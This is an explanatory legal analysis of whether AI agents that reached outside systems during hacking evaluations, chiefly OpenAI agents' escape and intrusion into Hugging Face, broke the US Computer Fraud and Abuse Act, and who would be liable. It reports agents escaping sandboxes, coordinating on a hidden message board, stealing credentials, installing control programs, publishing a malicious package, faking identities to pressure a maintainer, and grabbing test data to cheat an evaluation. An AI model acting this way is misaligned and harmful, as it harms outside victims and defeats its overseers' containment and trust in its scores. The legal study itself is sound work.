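# Whether AI agents that break out of test environments violate computer-crime law, and who would be the offender

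## What the agents did, and what the law has to decide

Breaking into somebody else's computer is a crime in most countries. Many of the statutes against it date from the 1980s and 1990s, and their drafters had in mind a person who intentionally enters a system without permission. In the summer of 2026, three AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents under test had entered, or tried to enter, the systems of outsiders who had not agreed to this. The largest case was the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking ability of its agents when they carried out the intrusion.

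A human hacker who did the same would probably have committed a crime. But no human typed these commands, so it is unclear whether the offender would be the agent, an engineer or the company, or whether there is an offender at all. Much depends on the details of each case, and the cases differ more than one would think from the headlines.

### Agents, sandboxes and hacking tests

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model produces a command, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which produces the next command. The loop can run for thousands of steps without a person directing each one. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) gives everyday examples of agents that book travel, read email and schedule appointments. An agent can use the same kind of loop to run commands on a server.

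Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which are tests of what it can or will do. Some evaluations test hacking, and a common format for these is the capture-the-flag challenge. In the set-up described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tester invents a scenario, hides a piece of secret information (the flag) on another machine in the network, and leaves the model to find its own way in. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks in which the agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve the flag. The tasks are hard, and some are impossible. Before July, 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

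All of this takes place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the programs inside it from reaching outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions and limit what those actions can affect. The isolation is rarely complete. OpenAI's agents had no internet connection of their own but needed to install ready-made software packages, so the company ran an internal service that fetched packages from the internet for them.

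Publicly sold models come with classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous activity. Developers commonly switch these off for hacking evaluations because a model that refuses to hack will score badly whether or not it has the ability, and a developer who trusts that score may release the model with safeguards too weak for what it can do. Anthropic's models kept their safety training and lost only the filters and monitoring, whereas OpenAI ran its models without classifiers and with their tendency to refuse hacking requests reduced. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called this kind of testing "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. With these safeguards removed, the sandbox is the main barrier between the model and other people's computers, and Anthropic concedes that the practice is safe "only if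 the evaluation is appropriately contained".

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the events to May, when agents in training runs started leaving one another notes in the package service. By 26 May, some of them had exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service, and on 4 July the volume of their activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, blocked the weaknesses it had identified and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. How much of this OpenAI's staff had understood by then bears on their state of mind.

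On 8 July agents reached the internet again, by a new route through the same service, and rebuilt their message board. On 9 July one of them broke out of its virtual computer into the machine underneath, then used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to get past OpenAI's controls on outgoing traffic. The same day agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, was running on the open internet, and made it their base.

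The next day an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where other agents could get them. On 11 July agents uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential credentials when they processed it, which they did. Later that day agents were running their own commands on those servers. The agents went from one server to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. On 13 July they got into Hugging Face's source code, and the last action investigators recovered was from that afternoon.

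By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. That access would have allowed more harm to customers than the agents caused. In a forensic timeline published later, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline. The agents seem to have been looking for material that would help them pass.

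Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own monitoring. Its staff shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines, and published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement (the FBI, according to Tuquero). It knew that an AI agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

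Two days later an alert went off at OpenAI, where agents had by then gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Staff who followed up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files on 20 July and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own clean-up. Those two credentials, along with other traces found in both investigations, linked the two incidents. By then a week had passed since the last recovered action. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part on 21 July. Hugging Face was the main victim, but OpenAI added a week later that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

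Accounts of the intrusion put its length at anything from under two days to four and a half, mostly because they count from different starting points. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and includes the agents' work outside Hugging Face, on the hijacked Modal application. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* separates this longer campaign from the roughly two and a half days the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems. The lowest figure probably counts from the first command that agents ran on a Hugging Face server. One agent's reasoning log records that command at 17:24 on 11 July, which, if the clock was set to UTC, was a little under 45 hours before the end. The two and a half days are the relevant period for a charge of unauthorised access to Hugging Face,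 while the earlier days matter to the Modal customer and the other account holders.

On 16 July Hugging Face reported "more than 17,000 recorded events", and its later timeline lists about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Both figures appear to describe the same log of the attacker's activity, the second after fuller analysis. They are minimums, since Hugging Face could count only what it recovered, and they count actions rather than break-ins. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* place more than 4,900 of the actions on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had extracted any secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

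Hugging Face, which saw the attack from outside, wrote of "an agent", but many were involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, all of them supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 took part in the main message board, where they left over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. These figures are estimates, because the investigators had more transcripts than they could read and relied heavily on AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". The agents ran on two models. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did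 most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

### The other disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found six runs, amounting to three incidents, in which a Claude model had got into the real systems of an outside organisation. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published its findings on 30 July had noticed nothing.

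In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. The company's web address happened to match the name of the fictional target. The model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. That run ended when the model's reasoning identified the target as real, whereas the Opus 4.7 runs continued after reaching the same conclusion.

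These models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Irregular, Anthropic's outside testing partner, supplied the environment, which had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt told the models they had no internet access.

Two more disclosures involved Irregular's environment. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models, in a capture-the-flag test at Irregular, had exploited a real website with the same domain as the invented target. Meta made its disclosure a day later. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), one of Meta's models exploited a security flaw in a third party's service after gaining internet access, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular's spokesperson called the problem the "exact same evaluation-environment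 issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

In the British case, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. The agents were working in a cyber range, a simulated network built to resemble a real one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise in late July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI states outright that this was not a sandbox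 escape. As OpenAI points out, the task prompt named the networks that were in scope, but nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet.

Of these disclosures, only the Hugging Face case involved agents defeating a barrier meant to contain them. The barrier was missing by mistake at Irregular and by choice at AISI. This makes no difference to the organisations whose systems the agents reached, since they gave no permission in any of the cases, but it does affect what the testers can say in their defence. A developer whose sandbox fails because of a previously unknown flaw can point to the precaution it took. A developer whose supplier left the connection open has to explain why nobody checked, although it can add that everyone involved believed the environment was closed and that the model's instructions described it that way. An institute that opened the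 connection itself can claim to be surprised by what the agents did with internet access, but not by the fact that they had it.

There may be many more incidents than the published ones. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a civil suit against OpenAI, alleges that the company recently admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Even if that is accurate, the figure is some evidence of how often containment fails, not a count of possible crimes, because an agent can escape control without intruding into anyone else's property. The takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster would presumably count as a loss of control, and it harmed chiefly OpenAI.

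### What a court would have to find

A crime normally has two parts. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is the act that the offence requires, along with any circumstances that make the act wrongful. For most hacking offences, it is access to a computer (entry or use) without authorisation (permission from someone entitled to give it). The mental element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind the offence requires. A prosecutor ordinarily has to prove both against the same defendant, which is difficult in the Hugging Face case. The agents carried out the intrusion, but the people whose states of mind a court knows how to examine worked at OpenAI, and as far as anyone has reported, none of them chose Hugging Face as a target or knew at the time that the agents were inside it. A prosecutor would therefore need to rely on rules of attribution, which determine when one party's act or state of mind counts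 as another's.

American criminal law usually distinguishes four states of mind, following the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Suppose an engineer starts a hacking evaluation and it ends in a break-in at an outside company. The engineer acted with intent if they wanted the break-in, and with knowledge if they didn't want it but were practically certain it would happen. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk, as an engineer would if they had watched agents get out before, saw that they might well do it again, and started the run anyway. Negligence requires no awareness of the risk. An engineer who never thought to check whether the sandbox had an internet connection is negligent if a reasonable engineer would have checked.

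Terms such as "reckless" have stricter meanings in law than in ordinary speech. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that letting the agent get as far as it did was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". That is a fair comment on the engineering, but a criminal court would ask who was aware of which risk, and when. Liability also depends heavily on the mental state that the particular statute requires. A careless tester does not commit an offence that requires intent, however bad the consequences, but someone who meant no harm may still commit an offence of recklessness.

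In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and may obtain a fine or a prison sentence. In a civil case, the injured party or a public authority sues, usually for money or an order to stop the conduct, and in general need only show that its version is more likely than not. Negligence is often enough for civil liability. One intrusion can lead to both kinds of case, and a company may have to pay even if prosecutors could not convict it.

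All the visible action has been civil or investigative. As of early December 2026, no criminal charge over any of these intrusions had been reported, though prosecutors can work for a long time before they announce anything. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and, with 14 others, asked it to preserve its records, as Tuquero reports. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice has also served an investigative subpoena. Another suit, besides California's, seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls that suit without merit.

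On 3 August the security technologist Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why nobody had charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal statute against hacking. Many people were asking the same question. Schneier compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program written by a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. Morris had not meant to cause damage on anything like that scale, but a federal jury convicted him under the CFAA.

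## What the US hacking statute forbids, offence by offence

Schneier's question has no single answer, because the CFAA creates separate offences with different elements. The Department of Justice's *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* (2015), a manual for federal prosecutors, lists seven. Its text dates from 2010 and has no legal force, but it is a good guide to how prosecutors read the statute. Three of the offences, which concern national security secrets, government computers and extortion, have little to do with the Hugging Face case. The other four cover obtaining information, fraud, damage and trafficking in passwords.

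Most of the offences require access to a "protected computer". Govinfo's official text, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, includes in that term any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication", however secure it is. In practice, this covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce. Hugging Face's servers qualify, as would those of nearly every other organisation the agents reached.

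### Obtaining information

Section 1030(a)(2)(C) makes it a crime to get information from a protected computer by intentionally entering a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access one has been given. The second alternative, which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Van Buren*, mainly concerns insiders. Reading a file counts as obtaining information, even if the intruder never copies it, and the prosecutor need not show damage, financial loss or a plan to use what the intruder read.

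A first offence is normally a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or to further another crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy), or if the information was worth more than $5,000. The Department of Justice suggests that prosecutors can value information by what it cost to develop or what thieves would pay for it. Four private code repositories would probably have cost more than $5,000 to develop.

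In 1986 Congress raised the mental state this offence requires from "knowingly" to "intentionally", because it worried about people who stumble into somebody else's files. The Senate committee explained that it did not mean to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. That history helps the developers, since the most obvious accusation against them is carelessness.

Under the Department of Justice's charging policy, *9-48.000*, last updated in May 2022, federal prosecutors will also not charge anyone with access without authorisation unless that person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Defendants cannot enforce this policy in court. A human who logged in with strangers' credentials would have known those facts, but an engineer who did not know that the agents had reached Hugging Face would not.

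### Fraud

Section 1030(a)(4) applies to someone who "knowingly and with intent to defraud" accesses a protected computer without authorisation, furthers the fraud by doing so, and obtains something of value. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, even for a first offence. The Supreme Court has said that "to defraud" primarily means to cheat, and Hugging Face called the whole intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" in its timeline, as quoted by Schneier on Security.

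Cheating on a test is an awkward fit for fraud, though, because the agents would have deceived OpenAI, which would have recorded a score they had not earned, while the property came from Hugging Face. Some civil courts have avoided this kind of difficulty by reading "fraud" in the CFAA as simple wrongdoing. In *Shurgard Storage Centers v. Safeguard Self Storage* (2000), it was enough to allege that a company had used dishonest methods to get a competitor's secrets. A hacker with stolen logins would easily meet that standard. On the stricter reading, which requires a trick or deceit, the prosecutor would have to explain whom the hacker deceived and what that victim lost.

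The value element is easier to satisfy. In *United States v. Czubinski* (1997), an appeals court overturned the conviction of a tax official who had browsed taxpayers' files out of curiosity. The court said that the value of information depends on the needs and objectives of the person who takes it, and Czubinski had no scheme that the files could serve. A human who took private test material to raise a score would have such a scheme.

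When an AI agent does the hacking, it is very hard to show that the company intended to defraud. OpenAI was running the test to find out what its models could do, and the cheating spoiled that measurement.

### The three damage offences

Section 1030(a)(5) contains three offences, which differ mainly in the state of mind each requires. Only (A) does not require access to the computer. For example, someone can damage a website by flooding it with traffic, without ever entering it. (B) and (C) apply only to outsiders, so an employee who merely exceeds their permissions commits neither.

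| Offence | The act, with its mental word | The result or further purpose, with its mental word | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) information | *intentionally* accesses | obtains information (no separate mental word) | 1 year, or 5 if aggravated |
| (a)(4) fraud | *knowingly* accesses | *intent to defraud*; obtains something of value | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) damage | *knowingly* causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command | *intentionally* causes damage | 1 year, or 10 with a listed harm |
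| (a)(5)(B) damage | *intentionally* accesses | *recklessly* causes damage | 1 year, or 5 with a listed harm |
| (a)(5)(C) damage | *intentionally* accesses | causes damage and loss (no separate mental word) | 1 year |

The listed harms are at least $5,000 of loss within a year, damage to ten or more protected computers, effects on medical care, physical injury, threats to public health or safety, and damage to certain US government computers. Prosecutors have to prove that one of these happened, but not that the defendant intended it. A previous conviction under the statute raises all the maximums in the table.

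"Loss" means any reasonable cost to a victim, including responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost through an interruption of service. The Department of Justice gives the example of a community college whose staff spend several hours checking its network after an intruder looks at a student database. They find nothing altered, but the loss is still about $7,500. Hugging Face put no figure on its costs in its July disclosure, but it rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists, so its loss very likely exceeded the $5,000 threshold. Some of its spending might not count, because courts have excluded new security measures unrelated to preventing further harm from the same offender, and the time a victim spends mainly on helping prosecutors.

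### Whether reading and copying count as damage

All three offences require damage, not just loss. The statute defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Copying a file seems to impair neither, because the owner still has the original and can still use it.

*Shurgard* is the main authority for the opposite view. An employee had emailed his employer's trade secrets to a competitor he was about to join, and the court held that this impaired the integrity of the data although nothing had been changed or erased. A few other civil courts agreed. The Department of Justice wrote in its manual that nobody had yet used this theory in a criminal case, and it told prosecutors to be cautious. It noted that civil plaintiffs could not rely on (a)(2), which may have encouraged judges to stretch "damage" for them. Criminal prosecutors can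 charge copying under (a)(2), so they don't need the broader reading. The Supreme Court's later remark in *Van Buren* that "damage" is about technological harms, such as corrupted files, further weakens the theory.

Logging in with a stolen password doesn't impair anything either, though it is evidence that the access was unauthorised. The intruder's next actions may be damage if they alter how the machine operates. The manual's examples include installing software that records keystrokes, deleting logs that would reveal an intrusion, and, from *United States v. Middleton* (2000), giving oneself greater permissions on a system.

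The agents did several things of this sort. According to OpenAI's technical report, they installed a control program on Hugging Face servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. In a connected cluster, they created a program with access to the underlying machine. They also changed a private source-code repository, although nobody merged the change into the main code. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. A charge of damage would therefore rest on the servers the agents took over, and the copied files would add little.

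Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is a weak defence, because a human who installs a control program on somebody else's server intends to change what the server does. Under the statutory definition, that can be intentional damage even if the hacker hopes everything will keep running smoothly.

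The offence in (A) could also cover the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's tests and that 15 real systems ran. The sender does not have to transmit the code directly to the victim. In *United States v. Sullivan* (2002), a court upheld the conviction of a defendant who had put malicious code in his employer's software. The code activated four months later and disabled several hundred handheld computers. A human who published a package like Mythos 5's would have knowingly caused its transmission. The dispute would be about whether the package damaged the systems that ran it and whether the publisher intended the damage.

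### The recklessness argument

The offence in (a)(5)(B) has attracted the most interest because many people suspect recklessness. *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), argues that a company faces "a plausible theory of recklessness" if it disables safeguards and runs a highly capable model in an environment connected to outside networks. The alert quotes the provision accurately but applies recklessness to the wrong element.

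A defendant commits this offence by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and, "as a result of such conduct" (the intentional access), recklessly causing damage. Suppose someone breaks into a company's server to look around and runs a scan that they know may crash it. If it crashes, they have committed the offence, even though they didn't want it to crash.

An engineer who starts a hacking test knowing that the agents might get out may be reckless about whether an intrusion will happen, but the CFAA contains no offence of recklessly causing an intrusion. If nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face or any other outside system as a target, no member of staff personally satisfies the first half of (B), and the prosecution would fail before a jury considered the disabled safeguards.

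Congress intended this. When it revised the damage offences in 1996, the Senate committee wrote in its report that anyone who "knowingly invades a system without authority" and causes significant loss should face punishment even if the damage was unintentional. The idea is that deliberate intruders are responsible for the consequences. The same reasoning explains (C), which requires no particular mental state about the damage. It still requires intentional access, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

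One of the cases cited by Cohen and colleagues fits this reading better than theirs. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a court accepted that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent where Porsche's remote software update had caused unintended damage to a car. The carmaker had sent the update on purpose. (The appeal in *Morris*, which they also cite, turned on a similar question about which elements the word "intentionally" governs.)

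The theory might still succeed if a prosecutor found an employee who knew that agents were entering outside systems and meant them to continue, or persuaded a court to treat the agents' deliberate access as the company's own. Only then would it matter whether OpenAI was reckless about damage, and people disagree about that too. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* finds every element of the crime other than state of mind in OpenAI's own announcement, but doubts that the test was criminally reckless, because removing guardrails is standard practice and the company had tried to contain the models.

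An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI for illegal access. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that companies therefore face criminal exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". The order may well lead to more prosecutions, but it cannot change the elements of the offence. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advisory, says that the order does not expand the CFAA's scope.

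### Attempts, conspiracies and other people's credentials

Section 1030(b) extends the statute to attempts and conspiracies. An attempt carries the same maximum sentence as the completed offence. In the AISI case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project and the maintainer refused it. A human who did that could face a charge of attempting an (a)(5)(A) offence. But an attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime, so a tester who was only reckless would not be guilty of one.

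A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. It would be easy to establish if seven hundred human hackers had shared tools and stolen credentials on a message board. For agents, a court would first have to decide whether programs can agree to anything. There is also no sign that anyone at OpenAI agreed with anyone else to attack Hugging Face. Congress added conspiracy to § 1030(b) in 2008 without making the penalties clear, so the Department of Justice advises prosecutors to charge even human conspirators under the general conspiracy statute, 18 U.S.C. § 371.

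One agent posted the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on the message board, which resembles trafficking in passwords under § 1030(a)(6), a misdemeanour on a first offence. Trafficking means transferring a password to another, with or without profit, but the offence also requires intent to defraud. It is also debatable whether an agent that passes a password to a second agent has transferred it to "another" when the same company runs both.

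Using the credentials may also fall under the federal identity-fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1028, as Above the Law suggests. Section 1028(a)(7) makes it a crime to knowingly use another person's means of identification, without lawful authority, in connection with a violation of federal law. A particular user's login may qualify as a means of identification more readily than a password for one of Hugging Face's own servers. In either case the charge requires an underlying violation, so adding it does little for a prosecutor who cannot identify who committed the hacking offence.

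### The same acts by a human hacker

Alston & Bird has no doubt that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to get into another organisation's systems would have committed a crime. The table is based on a single hypothetical stranger who did everything the agents did, knowing that the servers belonged to Hugging Face and that nobody had given permission. The last column lists what becomes doubtful when the stranger is replaced by the agents, which none of the developer's staff had directed at Hugging Face.

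| Offence | A human hacker | Doubtful when agents did it |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) information | Guilty. The hacker ran commands on 41 servers and copied private code and data. | Who accessed the servers, and whose intention counts |
| (a)(4) fraud | Arguable. The test files had value to a cheat, but courts differ on what "defraud" means. | Access; intent to defraud, since OpenAI was the one being cheated |
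| (a)(5)(A) intentional damage | Probably guilty. The hacker sent programs meant to change what the servers did. | Who knowingly caused the transmission; intent to damage |
| (a)(5)(B) reckless damage | Guilty, if taking over the servers was damage. | Intentional access; whose recklessness counts |
| (a)(5)(C) damage and loss | Guilty on the same condition. The clean-up was a loss. | Intentional access |
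| (a)(6) passwords | Arguable, if the hacker passed the logins to other people with intent to defraud. | Intent to defraud; whether a second agent is "another" |
| § 1030(b) attempt and conspiracy | Guilty of attempt for some failed break-ins; conspiracy only if other people joined in. | Intention; agreement |
| § 1028(a)(7) identity fraud | Probably guilty for the users' logins. | Who knowingly used them; the underlying crime |

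A prosecutor worried about the word "accesses" might turn to (a)(5)(A), which does not contain it. OpenAI knowingly ran a system that sent commands, so one could argue that it knowingly caused their transmission. But (a)(5)(A) also requires intent to cause damage, and OpenAI had set up its sandbox to keep the agents away from other people's computers.

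## Who accesses a computer when an AI agent does the work

In most hacking cases, both sides agree on who accessed the computer and argue about whether that person had permission, as Wu notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026), a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online digest. When an AI agent logs in to a website or runs a command on a server, it is unclear who accessed the computer. It might be the user who gave the agent the task, the company that supplies or runs the agent, or the software itself.

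The CFAA does not define access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took the word to mean entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file, folder or database. That reading helps to decide whether an entry has happened, but not who has entered when a person sets a goal and a program chooses the steps.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the CFAA, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) for a three-judge panel. The case is the closest authority there is, although it was about shopping and no agent had escaped a test environment.

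### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser in 2025 called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and comes with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.com, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

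Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity carried on and chose not to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string, a short text that identifies the software visiting a website. Doing so would have let Amazon block the Assistant. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the Assistant.

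In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and California's equivalent statute and asked for a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant until the court decides the case. Judge Maxine Chesney had indicated that it was a close call, but she granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity, through Comet, entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She accepted the many hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet as meeting the $5,000 loss requirement for a civil claim. The order banned the agent from Amazon's site and required Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

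Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures gathered people's social media contacts in one place, using their Facebook accounts with their consent. The Ninth Circuit held that the company broke the CFAA by continuing after Facebook had told it to stop. No court had applied that rule to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). But *Power Ventures* was about permission, and Chesney's short order assumed that Perplexity was the one entering Amazon's computers. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, McCarthy (2026) complained that the order made "zero effort" to consider whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant with a borrowed password.

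On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser. It argued that Apple does not visit Amazon when somebody shops there with Safari, even if Safari fills in the address and card details. Any intention belonged to the user, Perplexity said, because the Assistant was "mere computer software". Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously and takes its directions from Perplexity's servers. Perplexity had also described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", Stockopedia reports, and he suggested another one, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in.

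### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On 4 August 2026 the panel lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. Its reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person. In law that includes a company.
2. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the Assistant cannot be the one accessing Amazon.
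3. Accessing a computer means gaining entry to it, as in *Van Buren*.
4. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They received screenshots and sent instructions to the Assistant, which by itself is not gaining entry to Amazon.
5. The user, with the Assistant's help, is therefore the one who accesses Amazon.

The panel took the technical facts behind step 4 from a brief by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and others. It mostly asserted step 5 rather than arguing for it. Even if Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers, it doesn't follow that the user did.

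The panel supported its conclusion with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in civil CFAA cases too, because the same words define the crime. Amazon's reading was new, and the panel considered it far from the statute's purpose, which is "to prevent intentional intrusion onto someone else's computer". It might also have made ordinary shoppers criminally liable as conspirators or accomplices in Perplexity's access.

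Neither side's main precedent settled the question. The *Power Ventures* court assumed without discussion that the company had accessed Facebook. Perplexity cited *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a browser add-on passively recorded data that Facebook had already sent to its users. The trial judge declined to treat this as access to Facebook's computers, but the Assistant appears to do more than passively collect data.

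Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason. The California statute defines access more broadly and also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed. But the panel thought the focus was still on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

Amazon asked for a rehearing before 11 of the court's judges. Its best point was about users who never mention Amazon. When someone tells the Assistant to "order paper towels", Perplexity's system picks the Amazon store, presents the stored login and clicks through the pages. In that sequence, Amazon argued, "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions." Amazon also objected that the panel had not deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against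 Perplexity AI* (2026). MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry association supported the request, arguing that the ruling left companies deeply uncertain about when they are responsible for their agents' actions.

The court refused Amazon's request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The panel's reasoning still has a problem with the user who asks an agent to buy paper towels without choosing the shop. One can answer that the user's own computer still made the connection, but then access depends on whose machine it was, not on who chose the destination. And a user who did not know which shop the agent would pick can hardly have accessed Amazon's computers *intentionally*, as the offence requires.

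### How far the ruling binds

At the preliminary stage, a judge predicts who will win. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to Chesney. Amazon could still win with better evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant. The panel did not decide whether anyone had authorisation or whether Amazon's costs counted as loss.

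The panel's reading of the statute carries more weight than its prediction. Because the court published the opinion, federal trial judges in its nine states must follow its interpretation of "whoever" and "accesses" where the same issue arises. Those states include California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The panel also stressed that the CFAA means the same in civil and criminal cases, so a criminal defendant could cite the ruling. Appeals courts elsewhere are free to disagree.

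Smith wrote that the panel was not creating a legal regime for AI agents. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, or whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gained entry to the outside server.

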